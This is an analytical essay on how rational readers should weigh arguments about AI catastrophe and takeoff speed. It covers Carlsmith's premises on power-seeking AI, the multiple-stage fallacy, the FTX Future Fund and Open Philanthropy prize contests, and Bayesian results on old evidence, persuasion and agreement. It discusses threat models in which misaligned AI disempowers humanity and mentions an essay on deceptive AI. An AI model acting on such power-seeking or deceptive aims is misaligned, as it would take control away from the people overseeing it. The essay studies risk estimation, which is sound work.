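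Readers can also reach the same total while disagreeing about the premises. The philosopher David Wallace and an anonymous software engineer both arrived at an overall probability of about 2%. Wallace gave a 10% chance that the systems would be feasible by 2070, and a 95% chance of enormous damage if the first three premises held. The engineer put these probabilities at 90% and 10%. If both became certain that the systems were feasible and changed nothing else, Wallace's total would rise to about 17% and the engineer's to 2.5%.

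Multiplying the superforecasters' medians for the first three premises gives a 42% chance that all three are true, compared with Carlsmith's 21%. For the last three together, they gave only about 0.5%, compared with his 25%. They thought it quite likely that people will build powerful systems that are hard to make safe, but very unlikely that this will end in catastrophe. Part of the difference is about values, since the sixth premise concerns how bad a future under AI control would be. But replacing their 40% on that premise with Carlsmith's 95% would only raise the product of all six medians from 0.2% to 0.5%.

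Carlsmith's argument did not rely on a fast takeoff, but beliefs about takeoff affect its fourth and fifth premises. He doubted that a trillion dollars of damage would lead to total loss of control, especially if takeoff was slow. Leopold Aschenbrenner, another reviewer, thought people could correct misaligned systems fairly easily unless progress was extremely sudden. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Nate Soares argued that AI would probably pass very quickly through the stage where it could do a trillion dollars of damage but could not yet kill everyone. A warning would then be unlikely, and he expected governments to waste any they got, as he thought they had wasted the lesson of Covid-19. Carlsmith found the Covid example fairly compelling, but pointed to the strong public reaction to the nuclear accidents at Chernobyl and Three Mile Island.

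Vague wording probably widened the differences between readers. Garfinkel was unsure what counted as humanity losing power, and found it hard to judge the fourth and fifth premises separately because a trillion dollars of damage could mean a financial crash, a pandemic or a war. Carlsmith had warned that people who disagreed about a premise might be interpreting it differently.

### Does multiplying premises make the answer too low?

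Soares, whose total was the highest, also objected to the method. Someone who wants to look reasonably uncertain will give each premise about 50%. Six such premises give a total of about 1.6%, and three give 12.5%, whatever the subject. Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two, and Soares worried that it mostly reflected the number of steps. Yudkowsky calls this error the multiple-stage fallacy. Soares's example is the forecaster Nate Silver, who split Donald Trump's path to the 2016 Republican nomination into stages and badly underestimated his chances.

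The error comes from treating the premises as more independent than they are. Suppose there is an even chance that the world will handle AI badly. If it does, each of six premises has an 80% chance of being true, and otherwise each has a 20% chance. Each premise then has a 50% chance overall, and multiplying the six together gives 1.6%. But the correct probability that all six are true is ½ × 0.8⁶ + ½ × 0.2⁶, or 13%. If the first premise is true, the world is probably one that handles AI badly, so the second has a 68% chance. If both are true, the third has a 76% chance, and the chances for later premises approach 80% as each earlier one comes true. A forecaster who still gives the later premises 50% has forgotten to update on the earlier ones.

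Soares also objected that Carlsmith had broken only the case for catastrophe into separate conditions. One could instead list the conditions for survival, for example 20 years to prepare, an easy technical problem and a competent research community. If these had probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, humanity would have only a 22.5% chance of surviving.

Carlsmith had anticipated part of this. His appendix contains a version with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which also comes to about 5%. This is a weak check, because he was used to thinking in terms of the six premises and had tried to keep his answers consistent. He also warned that using very few premises can hide how many things have to happen. In his reply to Soares, he argued that some claims really do have many parts, such as a prediction that someone will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning, and that their probabilities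 should be multiplied. If one underlying cause connects several premises, such as Trump being an unusually good campaigner, he would make that cause a separate premise. He was also not convinced by Soares's three conditions for survival, since humanity might survive even if some of them are not met.

There is some evidence of the bias Soares described. Soares's own estimate was 77% with three premises and 69% with six. Daniel Kokotajlo's answers multiply to 44%, but he put the overall chance at 65%. The superforecasters' medians for the individual premises multiply to 0.2%, while their median for the whole argument was 1%. However, a product of medians need not match the median overall estimate, even when nobody makes a mistake.

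But the bias explains little of the gap between Soares and Carlsmith. Soares's total is about 13 times Carlsmith's with six premises and 17 times with three. They disagree about how hard it is to make AI safe and how well people would respond to failures, and they would still disagree however the argument was divided.

### Prizes for changing a funder's mind

In September 2022 the Future Fund, a charity financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered large rewards for arguments that changed its estimates. The estimates were the personal probabilities of Nick Beckstead, who ran the fund, and he described them as odds at which he would be willing to bet either way.

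| Claim | Estimate | $500,000 for moving it to | $1.5 million for moving it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from loss of control, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 15% | 7% or 35% | below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI by 2043 | 20% | 10% or 45% | below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI by 2100 | 60% | 30% | not offered |

Raising the first estimate from 15% to 35% requires evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 3, and raising it to 75% requires a ratio of 17. Beckstead already thought Carlsmith's probabilities were fairly reasonable, though perhaps somewhat low overall. He had found the reviews of the report helpful to varying degrees, but wrote that none would have won a large prize. The Future Fund also arranged for a panel of superforecasters to award separate prizes, in case the fund was unwilling to admit that it had spent tens of millions of dollars on a mistake.

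The contest never produced a result. FTX filed for bankruptcy that November, the fund's staff resigned, and Beckstead wrote that payment was now very unlikely. Open Philanthropy (2022) promised a smaller contest with different judges so that entrants' work would not go to waste.

Open Philanthropy (2023) offered $225,000 in six prizes for essays on when AGI would arrive or how likely it was to cause catastrophe. Two-thirds of an essay's score depended on how far it changed a judge's beliefs, and the rest on how well it clarified the concepts. The judges were Open Philanthropy employees who knew much the same research, and the organization's published research broadly represented their views. Yet before the contest, their estimates of the probability of catastrophe if AGI arrived by 2070 ranged from about 5% to about 50%.

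Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, named two winners of $50,000 from 135 entries. Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow argued that financial markets were not expecting AGI within 30 years. Quintin Pope argued that human evolution gives no reason to expect a sudden jump in AI's abilities, taking one side in the takeoff dispute about chimpanzees and humans. The other prizes went to David Wheaton on deceptive AI, Zach Freitas-Groff on estimating risk from past cases, Michael Cohen on the safety of AI trained by imitation, and Alex Bates on uncertainty in risk estimates.

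When a reader asked how far the judges had moved, Schukraft gave no figures but replied that he would not interpret the entries as "collectively moving our views a ton". He added that the judges had been looking for the best challenges to their worldview, so it was unsurprising that the winning essays were more sceptical of AI risk than the judges were. Since the winners all argued in the same direction, the small overall change can't be the result of strong opposing arguments cancelling out.

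The prizes are not evidence that anyone was persuaded, because the judges had to choose six winners even if no essay changed their views. The judges sometimes rewarded an essay for arguing clearly for a conclusion they rejected. Readers also disagreed about the winners. Several thought existing rebuttals had already answered the essay on financial markets. Another replied that the behavior of investors with money at stake was at least some evidence against AGI arriving soon.

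Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) gave a separate $75,000 prize to the Forecasting Research Institute for its 2022 tournament. Schukraft called the results the best recent challenge to the funder's views on AI. In December 2022, Open Philanthropy had also recommended $6.3 million in grants for the institute's research over three years, 28 times what it later offered the essay writers.

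## Can an argument without new data move a rational reader?

Quintin Pope's prize-winning essay was about human evolution, a subject his judges already knew about. Most arguments about takeoff likewise rely on facts that informed readers already know. For example, Yudkowsky and Christiano both knew that chimpanzees have smaller brains than people, but they disagreed about what follows from it. Bayes' rule accounts for a new observation by multiplying prior odds by a likelihood ratio, but it has no obvious place for a new argument about old observations.

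### The ideal reasoner

On the standard Bayesian theory of rational belief, your probabilities should obey the laws of probability and change by the updating rule when an observation arrives. The usual defence is that if your probabilities break these laws, a bookmaker can offer you several bets that each look fair to you but together lose you money whatever happens.

Taken strictly, Bayesian theory requires *logical omniscience*, or certainty about every truth of logic and mathematics. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this with the digits of pi. Suppose the 87,653rd digit is a 7. In standard logic, every mathematical truth follows from every other, so this fact follows from 1 + 1 = 2. A statement can't be less probable than something that implies it. An ideal Bayesian must therefore be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, without doing any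 calculation.

They contrast this with ordinary uncertainty. Someone who knows a computer's program may be unsure of its output because the input depends on an unseen coin toss, or because they haven't worked out what the program does. Thinking can reveal what the program does but not how the coin landed, and the updating rule deals only with uncertainty about the coin.

An ideal Bayesian who knew the facts about brains, computer chips and economic growth would already have worked out everything those facts imply about takeoff, so no essay on the subject could add to that. Real readers have not worked all this out, and it seems too harsh to call them irrational by that standard. The philosopher Daniel Garber remarked that not knowing the smallest prime above a million should be no more irrational than not knowing how many volumes the Library of Congress has.

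### Probabilities that change with thinking

The statistician I. J. Good saw the problem by 1950 and proposed weaker requirements for people who can't work everything out. He later used chess as an example. Both players can see the whole board, yet the probability a player assigns to winning reasonably changes as they analyse the position.

In 1967, the philosopher Ian Hacking argued that a bookmaker can't set out to exploit someone who bets against a mathematical theorem if neither of them knows the theorem, even though the bet is certain to lose. He therefore required people's probabilities to respect only what they already know. Someone who follows a proof has to adjust their probabilities to fit it, and so can change their mind without observing anything new.

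This permits a change of mind but may not determine its direction. Someone who learns that a hypothesis implies an observation can make their probabilities consistent by lowering the probability of the hypothesis, raising it, or leaving it unchanged and adjusting other probabilities. Garber (1983), in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, wanted a more definite answer.

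Garber started from a puzzle raised by another philosopher, Clark Glymour. In 1915 Einstein argued for his theory of gravity by showing that it explained a drift in Mercury's orbit. Astronomers had known about the drift for more than half a century, so its probability was already 1 whether or not the theory was true. The likelihood ratio was therefore 1, and the drift should have given Einstein no extra confidence. Garber's answer is that Einstein had also learned that his theory implied the drift.

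Garber treats "the theory implies the observation" as a claim like any other, which a person can be unsure of and then update on. He compares probability theory to a pocket calculator for one problem, rather than a robot that knows all of science. The user enters only the claims that matter, without their inner structure. Garber adds the logical requirement that anyone who is certain of a theory, and certain that it implies an observation, must also be certain of the observation.

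His numerical example is easiest to follow as 100 possible worlds that the person can't yet rule out. The person already knows the observation is true, so it holds in all of them.

| | Theory true | Theory false |
|---|---|---|
| Theory implies the observation | 30 | 10 |
| Theory does not imply it | 10 | 50 |

The theory starts with a probability of 40%, because it is true in 40 of the 100 worlds. When the person discovers the implication, only the 40 worlds in the top row remain. The theory is true in 30 of them, so its probability rises to 75%. The implication holds in 75% of the worlds where the theory is true and about 17% of those where it is false, so the likelihood ratio is 4.5. An argument can therefore have a likelihood ratio even if it brings no new observation.

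The size of the ratio depends on the numbers the person starts with. Garber proved that a person can hold numbers like these without contradiction, but not that a rational person must. Someone who thought the implication equally likely whether the theory was true or false would stay at 40% after learning of it. Garber also left it to historians to check whether Einstein had reasoned this way.

He mentions an exception that matters for takeoff. A theory built specifically to explain an observation gains no support from explaining it. Both sides in the takeoff dispute developed their cases while looking at the record of AI progress, so neither case gains much support merely from fitting that record.

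Takeoff arguments are also looser than Garber's example. No theory of fast takeoff strictly implies that humans would overtake chimpanzees so quickly, though such a theory may make this less surprising. In 2015 several philosophers extended Garber's solution to looser explanations. *Inductive explanation and Garber-style solutions to the problem of old evidence* argues that their versions are either unsound or poorly motivated. Howson, in *Putting on the Garber Style?*, rejects the whole approach and holds that ordinary Bayesian theory already contains a solution. So philosophers have no agreed formula for how far an essay on chimpanzees should move its readers, but that is no reason for readers to ignore a consequence they had overlooked.

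Garrabrant and his co-authors addressed the general problem with an algorithm that gives every mathematical statement a probability and revises it over time. They treat each probability as the market price of a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 50 cents means a probability of 50%.

Suppose one share pays $1 if a program's answer is 0, another pays $1 if it is 1, and each costs 60 cents. A trader who realises the program gives only one answer can sell one of each for $1.20 and will never owe more than $1. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) explains how the market counts such gains. As soon as a theorem-proving program shows that two statements can't both be true, one share in each is worth at most $1 in total, even if nobody knows which statement is false.

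Garrabrant and colleagues require prices for mathematical claims to be set so that no trading strategy a computer can calculate reasonably quickly makes unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. Any prices that meet this requirement come to reflect mathematical patterns, often long before anyone proves them. For example, if there is no quick way to predict the digits of pi, the price of the claim that a distant digit is a 7 settles near 10%.

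This shows that a reasoner can change its probabilities by thinking alone and still meet a strict standard, but it gives little practical help to someone reading about takeoff. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm impractical, and its guarantees concern the long run rather than the effect of one essay. The algorithm also relies on a steady supply of proofs, which essays about takeoff don't contain.

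### What an argument can change

An argument can show a reader that their numbers conflict. Suppose someone gives a 60% chance that AI research will be fully automated by 2040, and a 50% chance that takeoff will be fast if it is. They should then give fast takeoff at least a 30% chance, but they have been saying 10%. Pointing this out offers no new data, yet the reader has to change at least one of these numbers. One reader might raise fast takeoff to 30%. Another might lower full automation to 20% and leave fast takeoff at 10%. The same sound argument would then change one rational reader's view on takeoff and not the other's. Kokotajlo had a similar conflict, because his probabilities for Carlsmith's six premises did not multiply to his stated total.

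An argument can also introduce a possibility the reader had never considered, such as steady progress in AI that changes the economy suddenly. A reader who had imagined only a sudden jump in AI, or gradual change in both AI and the economy, had given this no probability. Bayes' rule can't correct this, because zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is still zero. The reader has to judge how much probability to move to the new possibility from the others.

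Correcting a likelihood can have a larger effect. Suppose a reader would give fast takeoff a 50% probability if they ignored AI's record of smooth progress. They think smooth progress is three times as likely before a slow takeoff as before a fast one, so the record lowers their probability to 25%. They then read about the toy model of software research, in which progress stays smooth as long as people do the work, whether or not it would explode once AI took over. If the model convinces them that the smooth record was equally likely before either kind of takeoff, the likelihood ratio rises from one third to 1, and their probability doubles to 50% without any new data.

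Each of these corrections works only once. An informed reader who has already made them has no reason to change their view when they hear the argument again, and the best-informed listeners at Harvard changed their views less than the others. But an argument that an informed reader hasn't heard can still change their probability, even if they already know every fact in it.

### The existence of a good argument as evidence

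Most readers can't check every step of an argument about AI research, but they can still ask how likely they would be to come across an argument this good if its conclusion were false.

Suppose a skilled advocate has a 95% chance of writing a strong case for fast takeoff if takeoff will be fast, and an 85% chance if it won't. (These figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured them.) The likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.85, or 1.12, so reading a strong case raises a rational reader's probability of fast takeoff from 25% to 27%. An equally skilled advocate then writes a strong case against fast takeoff, which had an 85% chance of happening if takeoff will be fast and a 95% chance if it won't. That ratio is 0.85/0.95, or 0.89, which returns the reader to exactly 25%.

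The ratio is so close to 1 because talented people can argue well for false conclusions, as competitive debaters do when they are assigned the wrong side. The more talented the advocate, the closer both percentages get to 100% and the weaker the evidence a strong case provides. A strong case would be better evidence if it came from someone who might have argued for either side. If an impartial researcher would argue for fast takeoff 60% of the time when it is true and 20% of the time when it is false, the likelihood ratio is 3, and the same reader moves from 25% to 50%.

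An advocate's failure can be more informative than success. On the figures above, a skilled advocate fails to produce a strong case 5% of the time if takeoff will be fast and 15% of the time if it won't. A reader who learns of such a failure should lower their probability of fast takeoff from 25% to 10%.

An advocate's concessions may also be more informative than the rest of the essay. *Strategic Argumentation* analyses an expert who has arguments for each of two options and chooses which to reveal. The listener can verify any argument the expert reveals but doesn't know how many the expert has. A biased expert exaggerates the case for the preferred option but never withholds all the unfavourable arguments. Christiano's admission that the chimpanzee example is awkward for him is therefore better evidence than the same remark from Yudkowsky would be.

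This way of reasoning is for people who can't judge an argument's content. Someone who has checked the argument, whether or not they found a mistake, has much better evidence than the fact that a clever person wrote it. Ten essays that repeat one argument for fast takeoff are also hardly better evidence than one, because others can easily copy an argument once somebody has found it.

### Movement that a reader can predict

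The example of the skilled advocate also illustrates a general rule, *conservation of expected evidence*. Before looking at some evidence, a person's average expected posterior must equal their prior:

prior = P(strong case) × posterior if strong + P(no strong case) × posterior if not

The reader who starts at 25% should put the chance of seeing a strong case for fast takeoff at 87.5% (0.25 × 95% + 0.75 × 85%). Seeing one would raise their estimate to about 27%, and not seeing one would lower it to 10%. The weighted average is 0.875 × 27.1% + 0.125 × 10%, or 25%. *Conservation of Expected Evidence* applies the rule to both the direction and the size of the changes. A reader can think a small rise is very likely, as long as a small chance of a large fall balances it.

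Suppose a reader who gives AI catastrophe a 20% chance picks up Yudkowsky and Soares's book and expects to finish it at 30%, however good or bad it turns out to be. This reader is making a mistake. They should already be at 30% if they have reason to believe the book's case is that strong, and otherwise they are expecting the book to raise their estimate more than it should.

The usual proof of this rule assumes a reasoner who makes no logical errors, so it doesn't automatically apply to people who learn by thinking. But Garrabrant and colleagues prove an approximate version for their algorithm. If a trader could reliably predict that tomorrow's price would be higher than today's, the trader could keep buying one day and selling the next forever, which their requirement forbids.

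A group can move in one direction without anyone being irrational. Everyone at a talk hears the same argument, and if it is better than they expected, they should all move towards its conclusion. Thirty people who do so have responded to one surprise, not 30 independent ones. A more suspicious pattern is readers of many different texts always moving towards the writer's view, because they could then predict the direction before reading. Studies of readers and audiences tend to find this pattern, which suggests that people give one-sided material slightly too much weight. However, there are few such studies, and researchers tend to test messages they expect to work.

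Under the same rule, rational readers who are about to hear both sides should expect no change in their probability on average, but they should expect it to move up or down unless they already know everything they will hear. If all the newcomers at a good debate left with exactly the probability they came with, that would be harder to defend than if many of them changed their minds and the average stayed the same.

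### What coherence proves

A case that contradicts itself can't be entirely true, so consistency is a minimum requirement. People also find a case convincing when its claims support one another, sometimes more convincing than they should.

Under the *conjunction rule*, two things can't both happen more often than either one happens. In 1983 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed how easily people break this rule. They described Linda, a bright, outspoken woman of 31 who had studied philosophy and cared deeply about social justice. They asked 142 students which was more probable, that she was a bank teller or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. The second answer can't be more probable, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, but 85% of the students chose it.

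Professional forecasters made the same mistake. At a forecasting conference in 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked some participants how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked others how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would break off relations. The typical answers were 0.14% for the break and 0.47% for the invasion and the break together. Adding the invasion made the scenario less probable, but it also made it easier to believe because it explained why relations might end.

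Readers can make the same mistake with detailed accounts of AI's future. Each event that "AI 2027" adds makes its scenario easier to imagine but less likely to come true as written. The same is true of the slower future that Narayanan and Kapoor describe, because it also depends on several things being true at once. The conjunction rule therefore favours neither side, but it is a reason not to treat the two stories as the only options. A reader could consistently give one 15% and the other 20%, and expect something else to happen.

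Sometimes the fit between claims is evidence that they are true. Suppose the police have ten equally likely suspects and two unreliable witnesses. Each witness names the culprit 30% of the time and otherwise picks one of the other nine at random. If one witness names Smith, the probability that he is guilty rises from 10% to 30%. If the other also names Smith, without having spoken to the first, it rises to 62%. Their agreement is fairly good evidence because they would rarely name the same wrong person by chance.

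Their agreement adds no evidence if the second witness copied the first, so Smith's probability stays at 30%. It also adds none if both witnesses guessed at random, because each would then name the culprit only 10% of the time. In that case, Smith's probability would stay at 10%.

In *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003), the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann proved that no measure of coherence can guarantee that a more coherent set of claims is more probable when everything else is equal, even with independent sources. A small example shows why, using two sets of three claims, A and B, with 100 possible worlds for each.

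| | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| All three claims true | 10 worlds | 10 worlds |
| One false | 30 | 20 |
| Two false | 0 | 60 |
| All three false | 60 | 10 |

Three independent sources now each assert one of the claims. If sources are ten times as likely to assert a claim when it is true, their reports make a possible world ten times less likely for each claim that is false in it. The chance that all of set A is true becomes 10/(10 + 3 + 0 + 0.06), or 77%, compared with 79% for set B. If sources are only twice as likely to assert a claim when it is true, the chances are 31% for A and 28% for B. Which set is more credible therefore depends on how reliable the sources are, so no ranking by coherence alone could be right in both cases.

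The philosopher Erik Olsson reached a similar result in *Against Coherence* (2005). He also stressed that agreement adds nothing unless the sources are at least partly independent and have some reliability of their own.

The claims in a typical case for fast or slow takeoff aren't independent, because one author or a group of colleagues chose them partly for how well they fit together. The case is more like one witness telling a consistent story than several witnesses agreeing. Agreement among separate measurements would be better evidence, but estimates of *r*, the returns to AI research, fall on both sides of the threshold for runaway progress.

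### Explanations fitted to known facts

Political campaigns, lawyers and financial advisers often try to persuade people by explaining facts that everybody already knows. The economists Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2021) built a theory of this kind of persuasion in *Using Models to Persuade*. They assume that a listener who hears several explanations of the same data adopts the one that makes the data most probable, given the listener's prior beliefs.

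Their main example is an entrepreneur whose first two companies failed and whose next three succeeded. An investor wants to know whether the sixth will succeed. Before seeing this record, the investor considers every success rate from 0 to 100% equally likely. If the rate has been the same for all five companies and stays the same, the sixth has a 57% chance of success. The entrepreneur would prefer the investor to believe that something changed after the second company, because then only the three successes count and the chance rises to 80%.

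This second explanation may be wrong, but it fits the results better. A constant success rate gives this exact sequence a probability of 1.7%, and a change after the second company gives it 8.3%. The investor therefore adopts the entrepreneur's explanation, even if somebody else has proposed the true one.

The investor forgets that the entrepreneur chose the turning point after seeing the results. A more careful investor might give a constant rate a 50% chance beforehand and split the other 50% equally among the four possible turning points. A change after the second company would still seem more likely than it did at first, but the prediction for the sixth company would be about 70%, not 80%.

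A persuader can't make people believe just anything in this way. Schwartzstein and Sunderam point out that nobody can persuade you that one successful free throw marks the next LeBron James. For a free throw to be such a strong sign of greatness, it would have to be very rare, and you know it isn't. In general, the better an explanation fits the facts, the less those facts can change the listener's mind, because expected facts are not very informative.

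Competition between persuaders strengthens this effect. Suppose a rival tells the investor that circumstances made all five results inevitable, whatever the entrepreneur's talent. This explanation fits the results perfectly, since it gives them a probability of 100%, but it also makes them useless for judging the entrepreneur. The investor therefore goes back to the original estimate of 50%. Schwartzstein and Sunderam find that facts tend to lose their influence when persuaders compete to explain them best. They suggest that this may be why people's beliefs often seem hard to change even though individual persuaders can change them.

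The takeoff dispute looks much like this. Yudkowsky's view and Christiano's both explain the smooth record of AI progress well, so a reader who accepts either explanation has little reason to change their mind because of that record. This gives readers a better reason to keep their views than the mere coherence of each case does. But it doesn't show that they are right to keep them, because in Schwartzstein and Sunderam's theory the listener can end up ignoring informative data.

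Their theory also assumes rather naive listeners, who don't invent explanations of their own or take into account that a persuader can choose an explanation after seeing the facts. Schwartzstein and Sunderam report that the main results still hold, but more weakly, when listeners are more sceptical of biased persuaders or average over explanations instead of picking one. Many informed readers of the takeoff debate do invent their own explanations, so the theory probably describes newcomers better.

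### When rival advocates bring out the truth

An older theory gives more reason for hope about debate. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, studied advocates who can withhold facts but can't lie, because the decision-maker can check whatever they say.

One advocate may then be enough, provided the decision-maker knows what the advocate wants and which facts matter. For example, if a seller has had a product tested but doesn't show the result, a sceptical buyer assumes it was bad. Sellers with good results therefore show them, which makes silence look even worse, until only those with the very worst results have any reason to keep quiet.

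A less sophisticated decision-maker can't rely on this reasoning. Competition between advocates doesn't always make up for that, but it can if their interests are sufficiently opposed, because each will reveal what the other hides. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2011) summarise this condition in *Competition in Persuasion* as a requirement that somebody wants the truth known, whatever it is.

Gentzkow and Kamenica also show how competition can fail. Two companies each sell a drug, and each drug has a 20% chance of working well for a given patient. Half the patients always buy whichever drug looks better, and the other half buy only if a drug is more likely than not to work well. Each company can let patients find out whether its own drug works for them, but can't reveal anything about its rival's.

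| | Share of patients for each company |
|---|---|
| Neither reveals | 25% and 25% |
| One reveals | 20% for that company, 40% for its rival |
| Both reveal | 34% and 34% |

Both companies would do best if both revealed the information, but each gains more customers by withholding it, whatever its rival does, so patients learn nothing. The problem disappears if each company can also test the other's drug. Gentzkow and Kamenica prove that competition is guaranteed not to reduce what people learn, whatever the competitors want, only if each competitor alone could supply as much information as all of them together.

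The debate over takeoff only partly meets these conditions. The two sides disagree strongly, and neither could misreport figures on economic growth or computer chips for long, because readers can check the published data. But in the best-known debates, nobody has argued for some of the positions that could be true. Yudkowsky and Christiano both expected some kind of takeoff, so neither had a reason to present the best case that none will happen.

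Much of the disagreement between the two sides is also about things that no one could reveal. Koçak and her colleagues traced most disagreements over existential risk to causal claims or forecasts. For example, no one can disclose the year in which world output will first double within 12 months, because no one knows it. On such questions, advocates can only offer competing explanations of what everyone already knows, as in Schwartzstein and Sunderam's theory.

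Some important facts are known only to AI companies, such as how much computing power their experiments use and how much AI has sped up their research. Yudkowsky, Christiano and their readers can't use these facts unless the companies publish them. If a company published results from the experiment on compute budgets that Ho and Whitfill proposed, whichever side the results supported would have good reason to draw attention to them.

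## Should rational experts who share their evidence end up agreeing?

Suppose AI companies published everything they know about their own research, so that experts on both sides of the takeoff dispute had the same evidence. Economists and mathematicians have proved several theorems showing that, under certain assumptions, rational people in roughly this position end up with the same or nearly the same probability. If those assumptions fit real experts, then when two of them still disagree after a full exchange of views, at least one is making a mistake.

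### Agreeing by exchanging numbers

Aumann (1976) proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* that if two people have the same prior and their posteriors for a claim are *common knowledge*, those posteriors are equal. Common knowledge means that both people know the two numbers, each knows that the other knows them, each knows that the other knows this, and so on. Two people who trust each other can get this common knowledge by telling each other their probabilities, without revealing the evidence behind them.

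A "prior" here covers every course that events might take, so it includes how likely each piece of evidence would be if the claim were true and if it were false. Two experts who both start by giving the claim a 50% chance still have different priors if they would read the same evidence differently.

The proof resembles counting people in a cinema. Each seat is an equally likely way the world might be, and the claim is true there if the person in the seat wears glasses. Ann knows which row the real world is in, and Ben knows which column. If it is common knowledge that Ann's probability is 30%, then 30% of the people in every row wear glasses, so 30% of the whole audience does too. If it is also common knowledge that Ben's probability is 40%, the same reasoning about columns gives 40% of the whole audience. These totals contradict each other, so Ann and Ben can't have common knowledge that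 their probabilities differ in this way.

Two people can know each other's probability estimates and still disagree. Aumann shows this with an example of four equally likely possibilities, the first of which is true.

| Possibility | Claim | What Ann thinks possible | What Ben thinks possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | 1 or 2 | 1, 2 or 3 |
| 2 | false | 1 or 2 | 1, 2 or 3 |
| 3 | false | 3 or 4 | 1, 2 or 3 |
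| 4 | true | 3 or 4 | 4 |

Ann gives the claim 50% and Ben gives it one third. Each can work out the other's number, but Ben can't be sure that Ann knows his. Ben then says "one third", which rules out possibility 4 for both of them. Ann says "50%" again. If possibility 3 were true, Ben's answer would have shown her that the claim was false, and she would have said zero. So Ben rules out possibility 3 and moves to 50%. Ann gave him the information he lacked by repeating her number, even though she seemed to be ignoring him.

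In *We Can't Disagree Forever* (1982), Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved that two people with the same prior and finite information always reach the same number if they take turns like this. They also constructed cases in which both people repeat their conflicting numbers for any number of rounds and then suddenly agree. In *Rational Dialogues* (2023), they showed that any finite conversation, however crazy it sounds, is rational in some setting. A transcript of two experts repeating themselves therefore can't prove that either is irrational.

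People can also agree without learning all they could from each other. Suppose Ann sees how one coin landed, Ben sees how another landed, and the claim is that the two coins match. Both say 50%, so they agree and stop talking, although they could have settled the question by sharing what they saw. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis found that such cases are rare in their framework. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) gives a condition under which people who agree will also be close to the answer they would give if they pooled all their information. Roughly, each person's information must be less useful once the other's is known. The coin example fails this condition because each coin is uninformative without the other.

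A conversation might have to be absurdly long to produce agreement, and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson at first suspected that this was why people disagree. But Aaronson (2005), in *The Complexity of Agreement*, proved the opposite. To come within ε of each other with probability 1 − δ, two people with the same prior need at most

1/(δε²) messages

The limit is 64 messages for a 75% chance of coming within 25 percentage points, and 1,000 for a 90% chance of coming within ten points. It does not depend on how much the two people know. Rational people can't predict which way their own estimates will move next, so the estimates move randomly between 0 and 1. As long as the two disagree by more than ε, each message tends to cause a step of about that size. A random walk with steps of size ε reaches 0 or 1 after about 1/ε² steps, and then it has to stop. *Tractable Agreement Protocols*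 (2024) gives similar limits for estimates of several quantities at once.

Real disputes don't work this way. In one of Aaronson's examples, Bob gives useful quantum computers by 2050 a 5% chance, and Alice replies that she thinks it is 90%. If they have the same prior, Alice should expect Bob's next estimate to be 90% on average, because her estimate already reflects everything she knows and his extra information could push it either way. Hardly anyone expects that of an opponent, and a worried participant in the eight-week study of AI risk who told a sceptic "25%" would not have expected the reply to average 25%. Andreoni and Mylovanov (2012) also observe in *Diverging Opinions* that disagreements persist even when they are common knowledge.

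So at least one assumption must be wrong. Cowen and Hanson (2004), in *Are Disagreements Honest?*, found that most of the assumptions can be relaxed without much effect. People need not be logically omniscient, for example, and a small chance that someone is lying or has misheard permits only a small disagreement. The exception is the common prior. In the model in Sethi and Yildiz (2009), *Public Disagreement*, people with different priors can still disagree after exchanging beliefs until everyone knows them.

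### Agreeing by waiting for data

People with different priors may still come to agree if they watch the same events for long enough. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that two such people's forecasts of all future data eventually converge, provided neither has ruled out anything the other considers possible (QuantEcon, *Merging of Opinions*). Parmigiani (2012), in *The Contributions of David Blackwell to Bayesian Decision Theory*, describes the people covered by the theorem as rational and "not too opinionated".

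Suppose one person starts out as if they had already seen a coin land heads once and tails once, and another as if they had seen ten heads and two tails. The first gives the next toss a 50% chance of heads, and the second gives it 83%. After both see 100 tosses, half of them heads, their estimates are 50% and 54%. After 1,000 tosses, again half of them heads, their estimates are 50% and 50.4%.

Two people's forecasts merge if neither has ruled out what the other thinks possible. In that case, the ratio of the probabilities they gave to everything that has happened so far settles down, whereas it would keep changing if they went on making different forecasts. *Almost Everybody Disagrees Almost All the Time* argues that rationality alone doesn't supply the substantive restrictions on beliefs that theories of learning need, so these should come from studying human behaviour.

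Unlike a coin toss, which can be repeated, takeoff will happen at most once. Experts can observe only the progress before it, and they may agree completely about that progress but still disagree about takeoff.

Suppose Nadia and Tom both give slow takeoff a 50% chance. They also agree that if takeoff will be slow, any given year of AI progress has a 90% chance of being smooth. If takeoff will be fast, Nadia puts that chance at only 50%, because she would expect some early jumps. Tom still puts it at 90%, because he expects a fast takeoff to follow years of ordinary progress. So Nadia thinks a smooth year is 1.8 times as likely under slow takeoff as under fast takeoff, while Tom thinks it is equally likely under both. For simplicity, both treat each year as separate evidence.

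| Smooth years so far | Slow takeoff: Nadia | Slow takeoff: Tom | Next year smooth: Nadia | Next year smooth: Tom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
| 5 | 95% | 50% | 88% | 90% |
| 10 | 99.7% | 50% | 90% | 90% |

After ten smooth years, Nadia's odds of slow takeoff have grown by a factor of 1.8¹⁰, or about 357, while Tom's have not changed. They started with the same probability and saw the same evidence, and they are now 50 points apart. But their forecasts for the next year have converged, as Blackwell and Dubins proved they would.

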